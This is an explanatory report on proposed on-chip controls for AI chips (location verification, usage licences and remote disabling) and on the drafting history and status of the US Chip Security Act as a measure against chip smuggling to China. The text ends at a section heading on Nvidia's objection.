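# Civil-liberties and sovereignty objections to location checks, usage licences and remote shutdown on AI chips

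## How on-chip controls for AI chips work

On-chip controls are features in a processor's hardware, firmware or required software that let someone other than its user check or limit its use. Three have been proposed for AI chips, the processors that train and run large artificial-intelligence models. Location verification checks that a chip is in or near the place where its owner has permission to keep it. Usage licensing lets a chip work fully only while it holds a valid, digitally signed permission, which the owner must renew. Remote disabling stops or slows a chip through an outside command. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed these controls mainly to enforce US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and some researchers also want to use them to enforce future international agreements on AI. Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, has objected, as have the Chinese government,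 countries that buy American chips, and defenders of civil liberties. Their reasons differ, and their objections depend largely on which of the three controls they have in mind.

### AI chips and export controls

Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. They were first built to draw video-game images, but they also suit neural networks because they carry out thousands of simple multiplications at once. The chips discussed here sit in data centres, and developers use them in huge numbers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips as an example of what it takes to train a leading model. Even so, by a 2023 count cited in the paper, fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced was a high-end AI chip for data centres.

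Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia's lead in design rests partly on software, because programmers have built on its CUDA platform since 2007. Nvidia owns no factories for advanced chips and relies on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to produce them. Such a factory costs well over ten billion dollars and needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands sells. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, put TSMC's share of the world's advanced semiconductors at over 90 percent as of 2023. This concentration is why people take on-chip controls seriously. A change to one company's designs or firmware (the low-level software stored on the device) would reach most of the world's advanced AI chips. Ansari (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Chester, argues in *Hardware-Level Governance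 of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, that the opportunity to use such controls is already narrowing.

Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods to certain countries or buyers. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them. Since October 2022, BIS rules have limited the sale of top-end AI chips to China and some other countries that the US government distrusts. The rules use performance thresholds to determine which chips are covered.

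Export restrictions take effect when a chip is sold, and the chip is much harder to track afterwards. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explained why in Tavenner's October 2026 interview, *Should We Track AI Chips?*. Chip designers often don't sell to the final user. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, largely outside the reach of US law enforcement, and every sale is a chance for diversion, which means moving a chip from its approved buyer or country to a forbidden one. Tavenner quotes an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise is wary of all such totals because they extrapolate from the cases that were caught. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use trade data, tips, companies' own disclosures and visits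 to buyers, but it has no routine way to check a chip's location.

### Signing keys and attestation

All three controls rest on digital signatures. A signer has two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to create a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, but cannot use it to create a new one. If someone alters a single character of the message, the check fails.

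In attestation, the chip holds a unique private key, which the manufacturer installs, and uses it to sign statements about its own identity and state, such as which firmware it is running. An outsider with only the public key can verify these statements but cannot order the chip to do anything. Nvidia's H100 already has the necessary parts. Ansari, drawing on work at the research organisation RAND, lists keys fused onto the GPU at manufacture, a start-up process that verifies signed firmware, and attestation reports that another processor can check. Nvidia also runs an attestation service that uses reference files to confirm a GPU's integrity.

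In a control that sends orders to the chip, the keys are held the other way round. An outside party, called the key holder, keeps the private key, and the chip carries the matching public key. The chip's circuitry acts on any message that passes the signature check. Ordinary computers have worked like this for years through Secure Boot, which stops a machine from starting if its firmware lacks the right signature. Nvidia is already a key holder in a narrow sense, because its chips run only firmware that it has signed.

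### Location verification

The leading method of location verification measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message. A computer at a known location, usually called a landmark server, generates a random number and sends it to the chip over the internet. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the signature. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip answered, and records how long the exchange took. The number has to be random and new each time. Otherwise the owner could collect signatures in advance, have an ordinary computer near the server return them, and ship the chip anywhere.

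No signal outruns light, and this turns the time into a limit on distance. If the round trip took time *t*, and signals travel at speed *v* at most, then the chip's distance *d* from the server satisfies

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

The distance is divided by two because the signal has to go out and come back. Light in a vacuum covers about 300 km per millisecond, so if a reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 km and the chip is within 600 km of the server. *AI compute governance*, an online essay on verifying chip location, instead uses the speed of light in optical fibre, about 200 km per millisecond, which would put the chip within 400 km. Only the 600 km limit is guaranteed, because the 400 km limit assumes that the signal went through fibre all the way, and a radio or satellite link could be faster.

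Both figures are upper limits, and the chip is usually much closer. The calculation treats the whole delay as straight-line travel, although some of it comes from computing the signature and from detours and queues in the network. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the vacuum bound. A chip 50 km away may well take 4 milliseconds to answer, which proves only that it is within 600 km of the server.

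The same arithmetic makes the method hard to cheat. An owner who delays the reply only makes the chip look as if it could be farther from the server, while a smuggler needs it to look closer. To pass for one in Malaysia, a chip in Shenzhen would have to answer a Malaysian server sooner than the speed of light allows. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if a slow reply leaves a forbidden country inside the circle of possible locations, regulators should assume the chip is there. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* adds that a heavy delay would produce a range of possible locations so wide, perhaps the entire globe, that it would itself be a warning sign.

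The distance bound must be tighter when a chip is supposed to be close to a prohibited country's border. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* uses the example of a chip that ought to be in Malaysia. The southern tip of Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is about 1,880 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip that replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 12 milliseconds can't be in Hainan. A decent connection can easily meet that limit. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply in under a millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign it. For users close to such borders, O'Gara and colleagues think satellite timing signals might have to supplement the internet.

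A single server can place the chip within a circle, and several servers give overlapping circles whose common area contains the chip. Operators can get a smaller area by estimating distance from the delays typical of a region's networks, but the chip is then no longer guaranteed to be inside it. An adversary can make the chip look closer than it is by using a satellite link or renting private fibre that takes a straighter route than ordinary traffic. An adversary can also shift the estimated position by slowing the replies to some of the servers. According to *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019), attackers who combined the two tricks against older methods could make a device appear within a few tens of kilometres of a location they chose. Those attacks partly exploited the internet's standard timing tools, which don't protect the integrity of the measurement. A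 signed random challenge fixes that weakness but doesn't stop an adversary from using a faster connection.

Published accuracy figures mostly fall in the tens of miles, although they don't all measure the same thing. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require checks for diversion on exported advanced chips, says the method finds a chip to within about 50 miles. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, also written in support of the bill, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), which presents a working service of this type with global coverage, reports locating addresses within 100 km (62 miles) across a large part of the area. The lowest published figure is a best case of about 20 miles, which Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) attributes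 to CSET via a report in Tech Times. This is compatible with a median of 60 miles. Twenty miles is about 32 km, which corresponds to a round trip of a third of a millisecond in fibre, so that accuracy leaves very little room for extra network delay.

This level of accuracy is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not to reliably tell two neighbouring data centres apart. However accurate the method is, it cannot show who is using the chip. If a customer in Shanghai rents a chip in Malaysia over the internet, the chip is still in its permitted location and passes the check.

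The location check described above assumes that only one device can produce a given chip's signature. An owner who extracts the chip's private key can load it onto another device that runs the same protocol, leave that device in Malaysia to answer the challenges, and take the real chip to China. The check will still pass, because the response times are those of a device in Malaysia. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat protecting this key as the main security problem and expect that chips will need better defences against tampering than they have now. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each GPU by physical quirks of its hardware instead of a key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

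CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares the timing method with other ways to locate a chip: satellite positioning, inference from network connections, inventory software, and inspections in person, by mail and by video. Only timing and in-person inspection met the paper's criteria. GPS is insecure because attackers can forge its signals, and a chip deep inside a data centre would also need an antenna.

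Location verification gives outsiders information about a chip but no power over it. Whoever runs the servers learns which chip answered, roughly where it was, and when. Repeated checks build up a history of each chip's movements. The exchange carries nothing about the models or data on the chip. If a chip turns up in the wrong place or stops answering, it keeps running, but the server operator can tell BIS, which can send an inspector or open a case. CSET would like a third party certified by BIS to run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

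On recent chips the method needs only software or firmware. In IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), which set out the early proposal, Brass and Aarne judged a pure-software version "both feasible and relatively cheap", with several dozen landmark servers and costs below a million dollars over several years. CSET later judged the cost feasible but "non-trivial". Both Transformer and the Foundation for American Innovation report successful demonstrations on the H100. The foundation infers that a firmware update could allow chips already abroad to be located. That seems right for chips with honest owners, but a smuggler has no reason to install the update. The regulator would then learn only that a chip had stopped responding, which is still a lead.

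Ansari rates the software version "near-term", meaning that it needs engineering but no fundamental research, and expects versions with strong physical protection to take longer. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking mandates in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it, though they never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account, but by then it was already offering Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software for data-centre GPUs that can also verify their location. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia supports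 the attestation behind the tool only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. On this evidence, a coarse location check is available now for recent chips whose owners cooperate, but not one that would hold up against a government with a well-equipped laboratory.

### Usage licensing

A usage licence is a small signed file, unrelated to the export licence that BIS grants to a seller. O'Gara and colleagues call this design offline licensing and divide it into the licence, a meter that records how much work the chip has done, and a throttle that cuts performance when the licence runs out. The chip needs no live connection, because an operator can obtain the file on one machine and carry it to another.

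Suppose a data centre operator wants to run a chip for another month. The operator sends the chip's device number to the licence provider and asks for a renewal. If the provider agrees, it issues a licence containing the device number, a serial number and the amount of work permitted, and signs it with its private key. The chip checks the signature against a public key held in memory that nobody can rewrite, so the operator cannot forge a licence. It compares the device number with its own, so the operator cannot use one licence on several chips. It also rejects serial numbers it has already accepted, so the operator cannot reuse an old licence.

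The chip then measures its use against the licence. It could count arithmetic operations, data moved to and from memory, energy, or hours, and many current GPUs already track several of these. James Petrie, whose 2024 design O'Gara and colleagues describe in detail, favours counting clock cycles, the regular pulses that time a processor's work, because they are easy to track, relatively hard to tamper with, and a fair proxy for the number of operations. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles per second completes about 3.9 quadrillion cycles in thirty days of continuous use. A monthly licence would allow roughly that many, and the chip would count down from that number as it ran.

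A usage licence can be limited by a counter or a calendar clock, which suit different purposes. With a counter, an idle chip keeps its allowance, so a thief who steals it on the second day of the month can use most of a month's computing at any time. With a clock, the licence expires on a set date whether or not the chip has been used. But the clock must keep correct time while the machine is off, so it needs its own protected power supply, which gives attackers something else to tamper with.

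Designers can choose what happens when a licence lapses. The chip may stop altogether, lose a single capability such as fast memory transfers, or run at a fraction of its speed. A RAND scheme that Ansari describes would cut the GPU to 1 percent of its performance. Petrie's version is harsher and also harder to remove. It spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which controls a piece of essential circuitry and checks licences independently. When a block's allowance reaches zero, it halts the circuitry it controls. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, which is less than half a percent of the H100's 80 billion. None of these methods damages the chip, and a new licence restores it to full speed.

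At a minimum, the key holder learns which chips are requesting renewal and how much computing each has done since the last one, which is enough to show how busy a data centre is. It does not learn what the chips were computing unless it requires a fuller report as a condition of renewal, which the cryptography does not prevent. The key holder has much more power than it would with a location check, because it can refuse to renew, attach conditions, or grant less than the owner asked for. Shorter licences give it more control. An owner with a year's allowance can ignore the key holder for months, but one who renews daily needs its consent every day. An honest owner's chips can also stop by accident if the key holder goes bankrupt or loses its servers for a week.

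Similar controls already exist in commercial products such as Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of chips they already own. A firmware version for AI chips could build on the H100's existing performance counters. This is the cheapest route but, in Ansari's assessment, the weakest against adversaries, because the counters were built for debugging and are accessible through firmware interfaces. A version that could withstand a determined owner needs new hardware, either Petrie's blocks or something like flexHEG, a proposed tamper-resistant unit that checks or enforces agreed rules on a chip's use. Scher and Thiergart give one of the more optimistic estimates, that engineers could design and test one form of flexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take leading chip firms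 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would need four more years to become widespread enough to matter. If a firm began in December 2026, its chips would reach that point between 2032 and 2034. Ansari rates hardware-enforced licensing as "requires R&D".

### Remote disabling

Remote disabling, which critics call a kill switch, uses the same cryptography as a licence. In the simplest version, the key holder writes an order for a specific chip to stop or slow down, adds a serial number so that nobody can replay an old order, then signs and sends it. The chip checks the signature against its stored public key and carries out the order if the signature is valid.

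A chip that needs a licence stops working if the licence is not renewed, while a chip that takes stop orders keeps running until one arrives. A smuggler who knows about the stop order can block it by keeping the chip off the internet or filtering its traffic. An ordinary customer, whose chips sit on a connected network and receive the manufacturer's updates, has no such protection. A stop order alone is therefore a poor defence against diversion but a rather effective way to put pressure on law-abiding users. A lapsing licence eventually stops the disconnected smuggler's chip, but it also makes every honest owner depend on regular renewals.

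A shutdown order can act within seconds of delivery, whereas a refused licence renewal takes effect only when the current allowance runs out. This difference shrinks as licences get shorter and nearly disappears with an hourly licence, which may be why the technical literature tends not to separate the two. Ansari defines remote disablement as declining to renew a licence, so that the chip degrades or halts, and notes that the key holder could withhold the renewal signal from chips diverted to an unauthorised jurisdiction.

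Disabling can also depend on where a chip is. Brass and Aarne describe "region locking", in which a chip automatically loses functions if it cannot verify its location using the timing measurement described above. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, an industry source explains how a chip with a security processor could include signed measurements from trusted servers in its start-up routine, and so establish to a limited degree that it was in North America and not in northeast Asia.

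Remote disabling gives the key holder almost no information, except perhaps an acknowledgement that the order arrived. To decide which chips to disable, the key holder needs another source, such as a location check, a customs file or an informant. Remote disabling does give the key holder a more drastic power than either of the other controls. In most designs, a new licence or a second order restores the chip. The exception is the tamper response in some flexHEG designs, which permanently disables the chip by blowing microscopic fuses when it detects physical intrusion.

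A weak form of remote shutdown needs only firmware. Chips like the H100 verify their firmware's signature at start-up, so the company that holds the signing key could write an update that checks for shutdown commands, though somebody would still have to install it. A version that the owner cannot remove needs purpose-built circuits, with the same lead times as licensing. Ansari rates the technology as "requires R&D" and calls the politics "speculative", because many states would find such a concentration of leverage unacceptable. Proposals to require several governments' consent before a shutdown exist only in outline.

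| | Location verification | Usage licensing | Remote disabling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the key holder learns** | Which chip answered, when, and roughly where it was (here the "key holder" is the server operator, who can only check the chip's signature) | Which chips seek renewal and how much computing they have used; more if renewal depends on it | Almost nothing, apart from a possible acknowledgement |
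| **What the key holder can do** | Report a misplaced or silent chip; no power over the chip itself | Refuse, shorten or attach conditions to the next licence | Stop or slow a chip that the order can reach |
| **What the chip needs** | Software or firmware on recent chips; better hardware to protect the key from a determined owner | Firmware for a weak version; new hardware for a strong one | Firmware for a weak version; new hardware for a strong one |
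| **Readiness in 2026** | Coarse checks available for cooperative owners of recent chips; unproven against a state | Commercial relatives exist; robust versions for AI chips need years of development | Robust versions need years of development; political acceptance doubtful |

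## The case for location checks, and what the US bills require

The United States attaches conditions to the sale of AI chips, but supporters of location checks say it has almost no way of knowing whether buyers keep to them. They argue that smugglers exploit this on a large scale, that BIS has too few people to catch them through visits, and that a reliable check would let the US government approve sales it now refuses. Their main bill, the Chip Security Act, has changed considerably since May 2025. By June 2026, its wording would have let the Commerce Department enforce it without adding any new feature to chips.

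### The evidence of smuggling

In March 2026 federal prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, for allegedly diverting the chips to Chinese buyers. The case gave the Chip Security Act new urgency in Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes what appears to be the same case, in which the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to peel off labels and reattach them. No court has yet tested these allegations, but both tricks would fool an inspector who counts machines and reads serial numbers.

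On 25 March the Justice Department announced a separate case against two Americans and a Chinese national accused of plotting to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million, or about $283,000 each. A single H100 sells for about $30,000 and a server containing eight of them for roughly $283,000, so the 600 are probably servers. If so, the alleged plot involved about 4,800 chips.

Estimates of the whole trade are much larger. Tavenner quotes a figure of 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025, more than four times the number of H100s needed to train a leading model. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The two estimates are compatible if smuggling grew in 2025, but the think tank's range is so wide that many figures would fit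 it. The 4,800 chips in the March case are about 1 percent of the larger figure, so most of that total is inferred from a few known cases, which is the reason Feldgoise gave for distrusting all such numbers.

Almost nobody now disputes that the smuggling happens. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China. The scale of the smuggling is still very uncertain, but this does little to weaken the supporters' argument, since a regulator that cannot say whether 10,000 or 300,000 chips are smuggled each year lacks a way to measure it.

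### Why supporters want location checks

BIS could in principle inspect chips in person, but the Center for a New American Security reported in 2025 that a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, which include some of the most likely routes into China. Timing checks use landmark servers and don't require a visit. Even if the server network cost several times the early IAPS estimate of under a million dollars, it would allow regular checks on every cooperating chip, which no realistic number of officers could provide.

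Support for location checks is unusually bipartisan. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that if the country is going to export these chips, it needs confidence that they don't "end up in the hands of the Chinese military". Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, has said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". In its *Action Alert* (2026), FDD Action, an advocacy group that favours a hard line on China, urged committee members to support the bill as a national security measure.

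Supporters also argue that location checks could make large exports easier to approve, a point meant to appeal to chip sellers and their foreign customers. An official deciding whether to license a large sale to a data centre in Malaysia has to weigh the chance that some of the chips will end up in China. Approving the sale is less risky if location checks would reveal this within days. The original bill's statement of purpose presents "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger, faster shipments to partner countries as possible benefits.

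This is the weakest part of the case. Buyers would be certain to get the checks, but no version of the bill obliges BIS to approve extra chips in return. Each version asks the Secretary of Commerce to recommend ways of loosening the rules for chips that carry the checks, and the Secretary could recommend none. The Congressional Budget Office's official cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), predicts that the bill would, at least at first, increase the number of export licences that BIS denies, though very few additional people would face penalties.

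The White House gave the idea cautious support before Congress acted. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends that the Commerce Department, the White House's science office, the National Security Council and industry explore the use of new and existing location verification features on advanced AI chips to make sure the chips are not in countries of concern. It also recommends working more closely with intelligence agencies on enforcement and checking more end users where the risk of diversion is high, especially in countries with no resident BIS officer. The plan does not commit the government to requiring location verification, but Huizenga, the bill's House sponsor, presents the bill as carrying out the plan's recommendation, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

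### The Chip Security Act as introduced

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 15 May. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, co-led the House bill, and FDD Action lists six other original cosponsors, three from each party. The texts are nearly identical, except that the Senate's gives the Defense Department a role in later assessments.

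Both texts cover advanced chips, and computers containing them, in four existing export-control categories. The Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days from enactment to require that each product be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification". The requirement would apply before anyone exported the product, re-exported it to another foreign country, or transferred it to someone else within a foreign country. The sponsors left the technique open, asking for whatever was "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law. That rules out waiting for a new generation of tamper-proof hardware and fits the coarse timing check fairly well.

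The bills would also require anyone with an export licence to report promptly to BIS on obtaining credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the place named in the licence application, that it had gone to a different user, or that someone had tampered with it or tried to. Apart from the location check, they would not require licence holders to look for such information.

BIS would gain the power to keep a register of exported chips, listing each chip's location and current user, and to demand the information needed to fill it. The May texts also required the Secretary to study further mechanisms, including ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function, but contained no clause about kill switches.

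### The 2025 drafts and the kill-switch clause

A substitute draft of the House bill, dated 15 July 2025, made the bill easier to live with. It doubled the deadline to a year, limited the bill to chips marketed for AI data centres, and let the Secretary waive the requirements, under certain conditions, if foreign chips without such checks were undermining the bill's goals. The draft also changed "outfitted with" to "secured by". An outfitted chip carries the mechanism, whereas a visiting inspector can secure a chip that carries nothing. The draft then listed what would count:

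- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic certifications by a company with headquarters in the United States that all its chips are accounted for, provided it keeps continuous and secure control of them;
- the timing check, using a trusted landmark server;
- any other method that the Secretary finds can establish location with significant confidence.

The certification is a company's formal statement about its stock of chips, and is unrelated to the cryptographic attestation a chip produces. Certification would suit an American cloud company that runs its own data centres abroad. The Super Micro indictment is a reason not to rely on it too heavily, since the accused man co-founded an American company.

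In the July draft, the clause that matters most to the bill's critics provides that nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here means making a chip's functions depend on its location, like the region locking that Brass and Aarne describe. The same clause covers anything that would undermine the chip's cybersecurity, and a neighbouring clause excludes a mandate for hardware-based location checks.

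Huizenga kept the clause in a discussion draft of 29 August 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), which would have attached the bill to that year's NDAA. The draft was unfinished, and its part on the register of chips still contained a drafter's bracketed question about what record the Secretary was supposed to keep. The bill did not become law that year, but Huizenga included the clause again in the next attempt, in June 2026. The clause therefore appears in drafts from before and after the committee vote of March 2026, though neither bill contained it when introduced in May 2025.

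The clause only prevents anyone from reading the Act as an order to the Secretary to require a kill switch, which is weaker than forbidding the Secretary to require one. BIS has other powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the June 2026 text states that the bill does not limit them. BIS uses its rule-making powers readily. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, reported a new interim rule in November 2026. The clause doesn't address whether those powers extend to requiring a shutdown feature. A lawyer might also argue that "direct" leaves room for things the Act merely allows. The clause doesn't stop manufacturers from adding a shutdown feature voluntarily.

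The clause still has some value, because a Secretary who wanted a kill switch could not claim that Congress had ordered it in this Act. The Secretary would have to defend the decision on other grounds, in public and probably in court.

### The committee's text and the June 2026 amendment

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026. In a release titled *UNANIMOUS*, Bill Huizenga's office described it as a response to the smuggling networks and front companies that keep moving American chips into China.

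The committee's text kept the one-year deadline and still permitted audits as a mechanism. But the mechanism now had to allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" to a destination of concern, rather than establish where a chip was. This test is easier, and even a coarse timing check can usually meet it.

The committee's text made the duty to report stricter. The May 2025 version required a company to report to BIS when it had credible information that something was wrong. Under the committee's text, Commerce would have a year to issue a rule requiring a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had *not* been diverted, after a reasonable time for checks or repairs. Companies would then have to report chips that stopped responding, which would close a loophole that smugglers could use by unplugging them.

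CBO estimated the cost to the government at $12 million between 2026 and 2031. This would pay for the equivalent of ten more BIS employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, to write the regulations, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. CBO listed on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. Because companies outside the licensing system would mostly be handing over information they already had, CBO expected their costs to stay below $214 million a year, the threshold at which federal law treats a private-sector mandate as expensive.

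The next version loosened several of these requirements. On 28 June 2026 Huizenga drafted the bill as an amendment to the House's new defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). It starts with an assessment of which mechanisms would work, what they would cost, and whether they would preserve American technological leadership. Commerce must report to Congress within 210 days, propose regulations within 270, and issue a final rule within a year. The requirement itself now applies only as far as it fits the report's recommendations. The rule "may include" the duty to report unconfirmed chips, which the committee's text had made compulsory.

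Other changes address likely objections from abroad. Commerce could vary the required mechanisms by region and company, according to the risk of diversion. It would have to explain how the rules apply in countries whose privacy or data-localisation laws restrict what data can leave. None of the requirements would apply to chips inside the United States. The kill-switch clause remains, but it now excludes only mechanisms that "meaningfully" undermine a chip's cybersecurity. The clause on hardware now excludes location checks that need physical changes to the chip, so a firmware update would be allowed.

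The bill's first version, in May 2025, would have required location verification for every covered chip within six months. The June 2026 version would let Commerce use inspections in one country, company certifications in another and timing checks in a third. Location verification is now one option among several, and the bill requires neither usage licences nor remote disabling.

### Status in December 2026

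The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In mid-July 2026, Senator Jim Banks secured a place in the Senate's version for his AI Overwatch Act, a separate bill to restrict sales of the most advanced chips (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). At about the same time, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three China-focused export measures to the NDAA: the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, which covers chip-making machinery.

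By mid-October the full House had passed its NDAA, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). On 13 November, Newsroom America described the three measures as still under consideration for inclusion in the NDAA.

Cotton's bill had gone to the Senate Banking Committee, whose chair, the South Carolina Republican Tim Scott, was an important holdout. On 3 December Scott signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported the next day that Scott's approval had been the last one needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures.

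The negotiators had not released the final text by then, though Faisal, citing Bloomberg, expected it within days. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as directing Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad, which suggests that the bill still allows a choice of mechanisms. Only the published text will show whether the bill keeps the kill-switch clause and how the clause is worded. After publication, the bill would still need final votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

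If the bill became law at the end of December 2026 with the June timetable, Commerce's report to Congress would be due in late July 2027 and its final rule in December 2027. A decision on whether to require improved mechanisms could take until the end of 2030, because the Secretary would have two years to assess them and another two to decide.

### Would the checks stop smuggling?

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who want the bill to be tougher. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill's audits are only "periodic". An operator who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. Nuclear inspectors address this problem by making short-notice visits as well as scheduled ones.

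The objection is right, and the Super Micro allegations show how a smuggler might prepare for an inspection. Unlike a nuclear cheat, who has something to hide, a chip smuggler has empty racks where the inspector expects full ones, and could fill them with dummy servers carrying the right labels. Given a few weeks' notice, a buyer could also borrow real chips from another site.

More inspectors would not help much with this, because surprise matters more than numbers. Suppose a buyer has shipped a tenth of its chips to China and filled the gaps with dummies. An inspector arrives unannounced, picks 30 chips at random, and has each one sign a random challenge, which a dummy can't do. The chance that all 30 are genuine is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent, so the inspector has about a 96 percent chance of catching the buyer. If the buyer has notice and the inspector can check only labels, the inspector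 may find nothing. The bill permits random visits and cryptographic checks but requires neither, so much depends on the rule Commerce writes.

Timing checks avoid most of this difficulty. They can run every day without anyone travelling, and moving a label with a hair dryer doesn't change the key inside the chip. An adversary could still defeat them by extracting that key, but that takes far more skill than relabelling a server. For the smuggling that prosecutors have described so far, the timing check looks clearly better than a scheduled audit, and the bill's flexibility is a drawback if it lets companies use the audit instead.

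It is less certain what BIS could do about a failed check. A chip already in China is out of its reach, and the company that bought it may be too, since a front company can close after a single shipment. But BIS would learn of a diversion sooner than it does now, when it may find out years later or never. It could then refuse the distributor's next order and look at the reseller's other customers. False alarms would offset part of this benefit. If 1 percent of a million monitored chips failed a check in some month because of maintenance or network faults, BIS would have 10,000 chips to ask about, and the ten additional employees in CBO's estimate would have to handle these inquiries alongside other work.

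Another gap is that the requirement applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so it would not cover the hundreds of thousands of chips that may have reached China before the rule takes effect. Rehman also thinks a year is far too long to wait for basic checks, given how fast AI is advancing, and wants Commerce to act well before the deadlines.

The most serious limit of location checks is that they do not address remote rental, which gives a Chinese company much of what it would get from smuggling. The June 2026 text deals with rental only slightly. It asks Commerce to look for mechanisms that would reveal whether someone has illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, but the binding requirement covers only diversion. Lawmakers have instead addressed rental in the AI Overwatch Act, which according to Faisal targets Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips in overseas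 data centres. Enforcing that rule would require checks on customers like those banks make, and knowing a chip's location would help little. Location checks could even increase demand for rented chips by making smuggled ones harder to get.

The checks would probably make smuggling slower, riskier and more expensive without ending it. That is a respectable result for an enforcement measure, and it doesn't require remote shutdown.

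### Paying informants instead

Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in April 2025. It would target the same smugglers without changing the chips, by setting up a reward programme at BIS modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for financial fraud. A person who reports an export violation would receive 10 to 30 percent of any fine that BIS collects as a result, and the bill would protect informants from retaliation by their employers.

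The whistleblower programme could expose schemes like the one alleged in the Super Micro case, because they need several people to do tasks such as renting the warehouse and building the dummies. Any of those people could earn more from one report than from a career in logistics. An informant can also know things that no location check reveals, such as who really owns a front company or who is renting a cluster. But the programme pays only when BIS can collect a fine, which is hard when the culprit is a shell company abroad. It also depends on someone deciding to talk, and gives BIS no regular information about where chips are. However, it adds nothing to a chip that a hacker could attack or a government could misuse, so it avoids nearly all the objections raised against on-chip controls.

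## Nvidia's objection to built-in controls, and its later adoption of tracking

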